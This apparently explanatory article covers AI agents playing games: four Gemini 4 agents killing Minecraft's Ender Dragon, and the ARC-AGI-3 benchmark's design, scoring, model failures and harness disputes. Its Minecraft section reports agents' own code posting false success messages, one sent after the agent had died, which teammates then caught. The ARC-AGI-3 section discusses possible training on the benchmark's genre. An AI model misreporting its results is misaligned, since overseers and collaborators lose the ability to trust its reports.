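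Nobody had assigned the agents roles, but ten minutes into the run one called janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat. Another, auratian, replied within a minute with a different plan. A third, gyldenia, answered "Copy that!" and went to look for food, beds and flint. The fourth, bulicame, dug for diamonds, while janesick made tools and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether. The team lit the portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

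In the Nether, three of the agents built shelters only two blocks high. Endermen, the creatures that drop ender pearls, teleport towards a player who looks at them, but they are nearly three blocks tall and can't fit inside. The team had 15 pearls after five and a half hours. Blaze powder took much longer, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve.

To find the stronghold, janesick used some geometry. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, so janesick threw two from different places and recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds. Each flight defines a line with a starting point P and a direction u, and the stronghold should be where the lines cross:

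P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

Each of the two horizontal coordinates gives one equation, which is enough to find the distances t₁ and t₂. The first line started at (17.5, −164.5) with direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed about 1,280 metres along it, at (432, −1376). The portal room turned out to be at (463, −1406), 43 metres from the crossing.

Minecraft players have used this trick for years, so the idea probably came from training data, but the agent still had to turn it into working code. The first line's numbers are written into the code as constants, so it was useful only for this search.

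On the way to the stronghold, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. Two teammates sent bulicame the eyes' exact location and the time the game would delete them, and bulicame picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare. The portal was open after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

The team spent the other half of the run on the dragon. About 21 hours in, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. It also worked out how to reach them without a pickaxe. The team could stack dirt to climb up beside a pillar, punch the crystal and dig back down by hand. They destroyed all ten crystals in the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

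Guides to this fight usually tell players to deal with the crystals, so the model had almost certainly read about them. Yet the team did not make this its plan until nearly eight hours after the portal opened. An agent can evidently know a fact about a game and still not use it at the right time.

### The functions that the agents kept

An agent's programs could store values and functions for its later programs to use. By the end, the agents had kept 146 of these, including 42 helper functions. Some helper functions counted items or made the player walk for a set time. One kept the player afloat in water, which is useful because Minecraft doesn't pause while the model is thinking, and each player had a program running only about 40% of the time.

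The most widely used helper, which 1,519 programs refer to, is a counter that makes code stop itself if it is still running after its program has reached the time limit. The agents wrote it because, with their tools, such leftover code could interfere with the next program. Another helper works around a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. After gyldenia warned the others about the quirk in the first twenty minutes, all four agents used the fix, in a total of 655 programs.

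These helpers are useful for almost any goal in Minecraft, and none is specific to dragons. The agents had instructions to build reusable tools, but the instructions didn't specify which ones, so the agents worked out from their own errors which functions were worth keeping. A programmer could have written the crafting fix in advance only if they had already run into the same quirk.

Faldor and colleagues did not test how much the helpers contributed. Tests of Voyager without its library showed that the library saved time but was rarely essential. The same might be true of these helpers, since a model can usually rewrite a function it has already written.

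Self-written code also produced false reports. One of auratian's programs announced a false success in the chat because the code that sent the message ran regardless of the outcome. Auratian corrected the mistake two minutes later. A message from janesick reported a safe return with twelve blaze powder one second after janesick had burned to death, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. Voyager had a separate critic to catch such errors, whereas these agents had only a general instruction to check their results and the ability to compare each other's messages.

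They died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player. According to Infobae, monsters caused 351 of these deaths, the dragon 69, drowning 67, falls into the void 57 and lava 47. At one point all four agents died on purpose by jumping into the void, because the dragon was stuck and would reset only once the End was empty.

### Who supplied what?

Compared with Voyager, people supplied much less of the software that was specific to Minecraft:

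| Part of the system | Voyager | Gemini 4 team |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of blocks and creatures | Mineflayer | Mineflayer |
| Path-finding | Mineflayer plugin | Mineflayer plugin |
| Functions for mining, smelting and fighting | Researchers | Agents, using Mineflayer's basic commands |
| Choice of the next step | GPT-4, following detailed rules for proposing tasks | Agents, from a one-paragraph objective |
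| Storage of code and notes | Skill library designed for the purpose | General tools for software work |
| Checks on success | Critic with Minecraft examples in its prompt | Agents, following general instructions |
| Knowledge of Minecraft | Training data, with an optional wiki | Training data |

Mineflayer gave the agents information that a human player can't see. It reported blocks hidden behind solid rock. It also gave access to the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current phase of behaviour, and the agents used this to write rules such as approaching only when the dragon was perched.

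The agents also had a web search tool, so they could have looked up a guide. Faldor and colleagues report finding no network requests in the programs, and no references to a web source in the programs or the chat. This is only indirect evidence that the agents didn't search, because they would have done so from their own machines, not from inside a Minecraft program. Whether they searched may not matter much, given how much the model had already learned in training.

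The agents therefore wrote the game logic themselves, so this is an example of programs reaching a goal without code that people wrote for it. It is much weaker evidence that the agents could handle situations their makers did not foresee.

### Cheaper and faster dragon kills

The paper gives two estimates of the run's cost, and press reports differ in which one they quote. The four players cost about $520 up to the dragon's death, which is the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives a final cost of $810, which also covers a further day of activity after the win and an observer agent that watched for cheating. Both estimates use an introductory price, and at the standard price they double to $1,040 and $1,620.

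Two hobby projects had killed the dragon shortly before. In one, a single agent running mostly on Claude Opus 5 took 3 hours and 56 minutes and 388 tool calls, at a cost of about $93, according to Tom's Hardware. It died once, and it played on Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage than on the Gemini team's Easy setting. But it had 37 ready-made tools for Minecraft. The other project combined a planner with a model that selects actions. It played on Peaceful, which removes most hostile monsters, and in a fixed world that speedrunners use, so its developer could know the layout in advance.

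The Gemini team needed about seven times as long as Claude, and spent some of that time finding and fixing faults that a tool's programmer would already have dealt with. This suggests that good ready-made tools save a lot of time, but the comparison can't show how much, because the two runs also used different models, worlds and numbers of players.

A person can also write the whole strategy. Sportskeeda's *Minecraft Redditor uses bot to kill Ender Dragon* describes a bot that waits for the dragon to come close and then blows it up with beds, which explode in the End. If it has no beds, it climbs the towers and destroys the crystals. Its maker says it can play the game from start to finish. In the fight shown on video, the bot lost only one heart of health, so it is far better at killing the dragon than the Gemini team was. But someone would have to write new code for it to pursue a different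 goal, such as building a lighthouse.

The Gemini team's set-up could accept the goal of building a lighthouse at once, since the dragon appears only in the objective. But Faldor and colleagues gave the agents only one goal, so we don't know whether the agents would build a good lighthouse.

### What a repeat would have to vary

The researchers published the first run they launched, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. But a set-up that wins only one time in five could also have won on its first attempt. Measuring reliability would take several runs in different worlds, preferably on Normal difficulty as well as Easy. At the standard price, ten runs of the same length would cost about $10,000.

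No run used a single agent, so the benefit of teamwork is also unknown. The agents rescued each other's belongings and shared fixes, but four players also die more often than one and have more belongings to rescue. A fair comparison would give one agent as many tokens as the whole team.

Other changes would help to identify what the agents' own functions contributed:

- Delete all stored functions after each program, and see how much longer the agents take.
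- Start a new team in a new world with the old team's functions, as Wang and colleagues did with Voyager's library.
- Give the Gemini agents the 37 tools that Claude had, or give Claude only Mineflayer.
- Hide the blocks behind rock and the dragon's internal state. Playing from the screen, as SIMA 2 does, would be a harder version of this test.

None of these would separate the agents' ability to learn from what the model had read about Minecraft. Researchers would have to change the rules of the game to do that, for example by making the crystals injure the dragon instead of healing it.

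## Can a program work out a goal that nobody states?

The four Gemini agents knew from the start that they had to kill the Ender Dragon. *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) launched in March 2026, tests whether a program can work out its goal for itself, as the goal-finding program in the two-room world had to.

### Games without instructions

The benchmark consists of 135 small games that an in-house studio made by hand. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, with a small risk of leaks because these models run on their makers' computers. It reserves the other 55 for its annual competition.

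Each game has several levels and takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

The prompt for language models begins: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains only how to reply, and that the model's whole reply will be carried over to its next turn. It doesn't mention what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, a model receives each picture as text, along with the number of the current level, and never sees its score. The clearest sign of success is therefore a rise in the level number.

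The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures with intentions. They contain no letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things like keys, or conventions like green for "go". Their names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. A model that has read thousands of Minecraft guides gets little help from them here.

ARC Prize also wanted the games to differ from each other. Its developers tested this by checking whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if the separate solutions took 200 lines each, a joint program of 200 lines would mean that the games were too similar.

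Random play should win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers allow a higher rate on the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In the game ls20, random play wins that level once in 355 attempts.

### Finding the goal of a painting game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reveals how some of the public games work. In cd82, one key rotates a container, another applies paint, and there is a target pattern in the top-left corner. A player who knows none of this might proceed as follows:

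1. Press each key and compare the pictures before and after. This reveals that one key turns the container and another applies paint.
2. Turn the container, apply paint again and see what is different. The container's direction determines which side gets the paint.
3. Look for parts of the picture that have no explanation yet. The pattern in the corner is one, and it resembles something that a player could make with paint.
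4. Form a guess, such as "copy the pattern", and compare it with alternatives, such as "cover everything with paint".
5. Make a copy of the pattern. If the level number goes up, the guess is probably right. If it doesn't, go back to step 3.

After step 4, the player has a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, which are most of what a person had to give the General Problem Solver. It then uses ordinary planning to pursue the goal.

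The guess is only "probably" right because a player can win for the wrong reason. A player who thinks the goal is to cover everything with paint might win a level whose target happens to be a single colour. Later levels combine what the player should have learned with new rules, so a wrong guess usually fails eventually.

### How the scoring works

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game in person and kept only the games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, so a typical person might not finish all of them.

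The paper, as revised in April 2026, defines the human baseline for each level as the "upper-median" number of actions. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. People who gave up don't count. If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the program took, its score for the level is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

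A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that takes three times as many scores 11%. Levels that the program doesn't complete score 0. Later levels carry more weight, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, and so on. Here is an invented example with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Program's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
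|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.07. The weights add up to 15, so the score for the game is 5.07 / 15, or 34%. The final result is the average over all games.

On level 1, the ratio of 10 to 8 is 1.25, which the formula cuts to 1.15 before squaring. (The paper's text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula allows 132%.) A second cap limits the score for a game to the weighted share of levels completed. In the example this share is 10/15, or 67%, so the cap doesn't change the score. It would lower the score of a program that was very fast on the first four levels but never finished the fifth.

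The paper's examples use five levels, although the paper requires every game to have at least six. Stanford's data page for *ARC-AGI-3* lists 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. In a seven-level game, the first level would contribute only 1/28 of the score.

### Success and speed in one number

This formula gives higher scores to programs that learn a game from little experience. In a preview competition in 2025, the winning entry scored 12.58% with a neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture. It explored as much as it could and relied on reaching a win by chance, so it didn't need any idea of the goal. Counting actions makes this kind of search score much lower.

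But the score combines how much of a game a program completes with how efficiently it plays. If one program completes all five levels of a game with twice the baseline number of actions, and another matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck, the first scores 25% and the second 40%, even though only the first has worked out the whole game. Similarly, a total of 30% could come from a program that finishes every game rather slowly or from one that finishes fewer than a third of them at human speed.

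To save money, ARC Prize also stops a program that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The paper describes the effect as negligible, because a level completed more slowly than that would score less than 4% anyway. But a program has to complete each level to reach the next, so one that explored slowly at first and then understood the game would lose its chance at the later levels, which carry the most weight.

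The mixture may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. If so, differences in these models' scores mostly reflect how many levels they complete. Reporting the share of completed levels next to the score would still remove the doubt.

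The formula counts only moves in the game, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score. GPT-6 Astra's best run with ARC Prize's standard software cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Scores since March

ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple. It is the same for every model, provides no tools and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The table shows results with this harness on the semi-private games:

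| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |

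The last three scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on December 4. ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher scores for several of these models, apparently because it uses each model's best score with any harness. For example, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

The rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months is too large to be an accident. Smaller differences are harder to interpret because ARC Prize runs each test only once. Scores also depend on the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum setting and 17.5% at the low setting. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carries forward. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 was tested only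 at its "high" setting, so it might have scored above 30.2% at another setting.

It is unclear how hard the semi-private games are. The paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones. However, in its current testing policy, ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private set than on the public one. The private games can still test whether a model copes with unfamiliar rules, but the policy gives no reason to think that they are harder overall.

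### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

Between the launch and Opus 4.8, ARC Prize tested GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. It then examined 160 recordings of the two models' play to see where their reasoning failed. Its staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

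The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not how it could help reach the goal. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had detected the paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the target, and it scored 0%. It completed the first of the five steps above and only fragments of the rest.

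Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated the painting game as a falling-sand simulation or a puzzle about flooding a board with colour. The designers had removed familiar symbols from the games, but even a vague resemblance led the models to test the wrong things. Lumine made a similar mistake when it kept trying to jump in a game that has no jumping.

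The third problem was that a model could win a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. In ka59, the player has to get two characters to two targets. Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level requires the player to match shapes and push things. Opus 4.7 kept that assumption, added another that it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered.

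Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but didn't commit to it. In the game ar25, objects move as mirror images of each other. Opus 4.7 identified this by its fourth step and completed the first level. On the second level, it found after 227 steps that the mirror line could move, but then invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

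The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct because the model didn't provide its reasoning in the normal test. ARC Prize instead used separate runs that prompted it to explain how it understood the game, which may have changed how it played. Opus 4.7's written reasoning may also leave out some of what determined its moves. The ka59 result is still convincing, because Opus 4.7's behaviour on the second level fits the mistaken theory it had written down.

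### Writing the rules down

Newer models got better at describing a game in general terms. According to ARC Prize's notes on Opus 4.8, partly reproduced in Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model treated what it saw as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated it as pictures.

Opus 5 went further and wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a mirror game, if the mirror is in column m, an object in column x has its reflection in column 2m − x. With the mirror in column 30, a player who needs the reflection in column 40 can calculate that the object belongs in column 20 instead of trying one position after another. Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had finished before, four of them with human efficiency or better.

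GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand. In s5i5, a game with parts that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a three-step plan for the parts with colours 8 and 10. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", records where to click to rotate a part. In wa30, it wrote down the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

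Such notes are useful because a single picture has 4,096 cells, and a record of every picture would soon exceed what a model can take in at once. A few lines can hold the rules, the current state and the unfinished plan. They also give Astra an explicit model of the game's world to plan with. Opus 4.7 could carry notes forward too, but keeping notes doesn't correct a false theory.

ARC Prize saw similar notes from other models but considered Astra's unusually precise and dense. It did not test how much the notation helped, for example by making Astra write its notes in plain English. A model that has figured out more about a game may write better notes because it has more to write down.

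### Did the newer models practise on similar games?

A less flattering explanation for the rise in scores is that AI companies trained their models on games of this type. The paper describes how a company could do this for the earlier ARC puzzles. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, an automatic checker picks out the correct solutions, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of puzzles, little in the private test is likely to be new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not.

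The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of *ARC-AGI-3* had become public, and that the company has not explained the improvement. This is only grounds for suspicion, but Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, provides better evidence. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on *ARC-AGI-3*.

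In one of Ning's games, which had common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It can't have learned them by experimenting, so it must have recognised the type of game or guessed well. In another game, which combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

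Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that a game with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some *ARC-AGI-3* games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve across Witness more broadly, but by much less.

The two improvements are also hard to compare in size. The *ARC-AGI-3* formula squares efficiency and gives most weight to late levels, so a model that gets somewhat better at understanding games can multiply its score. The rise from 1.5% to 30.2% may therefore exaggerate how much Opus 5 had improved. This would explain part of the difference between the benchmarks without assuming any special training, but not why Opus 5 did worse on the unfamiliar game.

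The 2026 competition supports the idea that preparation can help a great deal. Tufa Labs won the *ARC-AGI-3* track with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Entrants may build systems specifically for these games, and ARC Prize judges them on private games they have never seen. A high score on the private games therefore doesn't rule out a lot of practice on similar ones.

Even a model with such practice would have to work out the unstated goal of each private game. Like AdA's discovery of hidden rules, this would be system-centric generalisation in Chollet's terms, because the developers would have known what kind of game was coming. Ning expects companies to train for *ARC-AGI-3* first and then for stranger puzzles as researchers publish them, much as they moved from simple coding tests to harder ones. If that happens, each new benchmark will be most informative about models finished before its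 release.

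## How much of the success comes from code written for the task?

People can prepare a model for a test by training it on similar games or by improving its harness, the software that gives the model observations and tools, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A harness may contain anything from a notepad to a complete strategy, so a good score can depend heavily on the work of the people who wrote it.

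### Three tests of an aid

The simplest test is to remove an aid and see how far the score falls. If the score stays the same, the aid wasn't contributing. A large fall is harder to interpret, because general and task-specific aids can both be essential. The robot in the two-room world fails without its general path-finder, but it may also fail without the task-specific line "once through the door, go to the lamp".

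Testing the aid on a task that its makers had not seen separates these two cases, because only the path-finder would still help. The result also depends on how different the new task is. The Claude agent that killed the Ender Dragon had 37 ready-made tools, which would help with many other goals in Minecraft but not in a card game.

The third test is whether one shared program is much shorter than two separate ones. ARC Prize's check for overly similar games, which compares a joint program with half the combined length of two separate ones, is a version of this. The idea works for aids too. Here are some invented program lengths:

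| Tasks | Lines per task | Lines shared by all | Separate programs | One joint program | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 20 | 500 | 480 | 4% |
| 2 | 250 | 200 | 500 | 300 | 40% |
| 100 | 250 | 200 | 25,000 | 5,200 | 79% |

In the second row, both tasks use the same 200 lines of path-finding and search code, and each needs another 50 lines of its own. With 100 tasks, sharing those 200 lines would save far more code.

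ARC Prize's threshold of one half allows very similar games to count as different. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so if the separate solutions are as short as possible, a joint program can't be less than half their combined length. It can equal half only if a single solution wins both games. The two tasks in the second row would therefore count as different, although they share 80% of their code. Line counts also don't measure what a model learned in training, and a one-line call to a language model can draw on a great deal of knowledge.

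### A harness built on three games

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of whether harnesses built on some games help a model play others. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't had access to. Without a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both a variant of the game tr87 and the game bp35. With Duke University's harness, it scored 97.1% on the tr87 variant but still 0% on bp35. ARC Prize likens the Duke harness to a later competition entry that turns the game's state into Python variables and has a model explore it by writing and running code.

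This is evidence that a harness built on a few games can work extremely well in some new games and not at all in others. The paper draws a broader conclusion, treating it as clear evidence that a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over from seen games to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise describes the 97.1% as a result on a known game. But tr87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers built on, so the 97.1% is itself a success on an unseen game. The tr87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls.

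ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves. The whole score depends on the harness, which would be useless in any other game.

### Keeping past reasoning

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two aids that contain nothing about games. ARC Prize's standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each turn.

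The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character for each of a picture's 4,096 cells, the record could hold at most 42 pictures. Some levels take many more actions than that. The longest human baseline for a public level is 578 actions (Rodionov, 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*).

OpenAI switched on one setting that keeps past reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old context instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates) because it thought less before each action. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

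These settings do well on the tests of generality. The score is much lower without them, OpenAI already used them in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and the same code works for every game. They are a form of memory, which is one of the most general facilitating functions.

However, the size of the gain partly reflects how OpenAI trains its models. The models learn to work with their past reasoning available, so deleting it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) explains that comparing harnesses on a fixed model doesn't separate what each harness offers from how well the model has learned to use it. In Mu's experiments, some harnesses did worse than the original at first but better once the model had trained with them. A model that had never relied on retained reasoning might therefore lose less without it.

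ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning state and uses compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, with carried notes | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
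| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The last row is surprising because a model with reasoning switched off should have little hidden reasoning to keep. Better handling of the long history probably explains much of the gain in that row. The adapter was also cheaper, at $17,332 instead of $26,098 for the maximum setting.

### The dispute over what to measure

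ARC Prize wants to measure the intelligence of a model, not the human intelligence that went into a system built for its games. It points out that designers can raise a score by putting enough instructions into a harness, without making the model better at anything else. Its co-founder François Chollet argues that ordinary people solve the games without special guidance, so a general AI shouldn't need any either. A single minimal harness also makes it easier to compare companies' models.

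OpenAI replies that tests rarely measure a model in isolation, because every result also depends on the settings, harness and prompt. A minimal harness is one of these choices. The comparison with people supports OpenAI, since human testers don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize can answer that its standard harness provides all the information needed and lets the model decide what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under these conditions, which suggests that a strong model can do well with notes alone.

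OpenAI and Chollet disagree less than this suggests. OpenAI didn't ask to add game strategies, and Chollet accepted its main complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that nobody developed for *ARC-AGI-3* and that are available to anyone who runs the model through the company's programming interface. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately.

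Chollet's distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because it depends on why a company developed a setting. A company could design one for the benchmark and then offer it to every customer. The distinction also doesn't settle which general tools to allow. A Python interpreter is widely available and nobody invented it for these games, yet ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default, and its human testers had no interpreter either.

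Headlines can hide such differences in testing. The Decoder's article compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had tested on the public games and ARC Prize on the semi-private ones, so these figures can't establish which model was better.

### Switching perception and memory on and off

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, tested two common aids separately. Their perception module turned the screen into text such as "Box at (2,3)", in these games by reading the positions directly from the game program. Their memory module stored recent moves and prompted the model to reflect on the last one. The table gives average scores for one model in each game:

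| Game and model | No aids | Memory | Perception | Both | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Tetris, o4-mini | 15.0 | 14.7 | 38.0 | 25.3 | 10.2 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 | 100.4 |
| Candy Crush, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126.3 | 187.3 | 270.3 | 484.0 | 116.5 |

Perception helped most in Sokoban and Tetris, where the exact position of each piece matters. Memory helped weaker models in 2048, a game about sliding and merging numbered tiles, because they tended to repeat invalid moves. But memory only raised GPT-4o from far below random play to slightly above it, so it mostly corrected a fault and didn't produce skilful play. With only three runs per game, some differences may be due to chance, such as o4-mini's lower Tetris score with both aids than with perception alone.

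The memory module is more general than the perception module because the same method works in every game. Perception is a general idea, but someone has to write code to read each game's internal state. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Sokoban and 2048. Its memory module used OpenAI's o3 to write the reflections, so when a weaker model improved, some of the improvement may have come from o3.

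### Aids for models that can program

Rodionov's study of *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that stronger models need fewer such aids. All its agents used Codex, with files, a command line and Python. One version had instructions to describe the game in words. The others successively added a requirement to keep a runnable model of the game, prompts to simplify that model, and programs that check it by replaying every recorded move. These are the scores on the 25 public games:

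| Model and effort | Description in words | Plus runnable model | Plus simplification | Plus replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Scores were always highest with the full set of aids, 2 to 13 points above those with the description in words. On average, scores rose by about 38 points from the weakest setting to the strongest. Requiring a runnable model made GPT-5.5 perform worse, perhaps because maintaining the model took effort away from playing. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

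At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with the description alone and scored 96%. The full set of aids raised its score to 99% and more than tripled the number of tokens used. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the same model scored 13.3% on these games. The conditions differed in several ways, and Sol came out after the games were public. Still, most of the improvement seems to have come from a general coding agent rather than the special instructions.

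A coding agent can write task-specific code itself. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra only the means to write and run code, the model wrote a maze solver for the game tu93, extended it to cover combat and moving guards, and added a script to check its predictions.

Saving such programs can also help. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that starts without hand-made game tools and lets the model save notes and routines as it plays. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 20.54% on the public games, compared with 8.25% for Hermes, another general harness. Hermes completed more levels, 70 to 64, but it kept writing similar scripts from scratch. On the levels it completed, it used 15.3 times as many actions as people, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness. The two harnesses also had different stopping rules, and a run that is allowed to continue for longer can complete more levels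 slowly.

### Can models improve their own harness?

A model that can write its own aids might not need a human designer. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write a complete harness for *ARC-AGI-3*, play five public games with it, study the results and revise the code twice. They ran this process 27 times, with nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, and tested every version on 20 other games that the models couldn't learn from.

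The initial harnesses scored about the same on both sets of games, 26.1 and 24.5. The two revisions raised the average by 8.42 points on the five development games but by only 2.80 on the held-out games, so about two thirds of the gain did not carry over. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, which means the revisions may not have improved performance on those games.

Some harnesses changed much more than the average. One GPT-5.6 Sol harness improved from 29 to 54 on the held-out games after changes to its memory, observations and action limits. Another fell from 44 to 22 after Sol replaced its continuous conversation with separate calls and short notes, although this also cut its cost by more than three quarters. The models never kept an old version unchanged. Choosing whichever version did best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.53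 points, but the researchers devised this rule after seeing the results.

People were still better at designing a harness for some models. With Opus 5, the models' own final harnesses averaged 40 on the 20 held-out games, while Tycho, a harness designed with human guidance, scored 100 on every public game. The comparison overstates the difference because Tycho's makers used all the public games to choose its final design. GPT-6 Astra's self-written harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, which leaves little for a human designer to improve.

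### Pokémon with less help

The aids given to models playing Pokémon have shrunk as the models have improved. In these role-playing games, a player explores a large map, trains creatures and wins badges. *Research Notes*, a 2025 account of three models playing Pokémon Red, calls the models' vision "Really Bad". It also considers giving Claude a map of explored areas and a second copy of the model used only for navigation.

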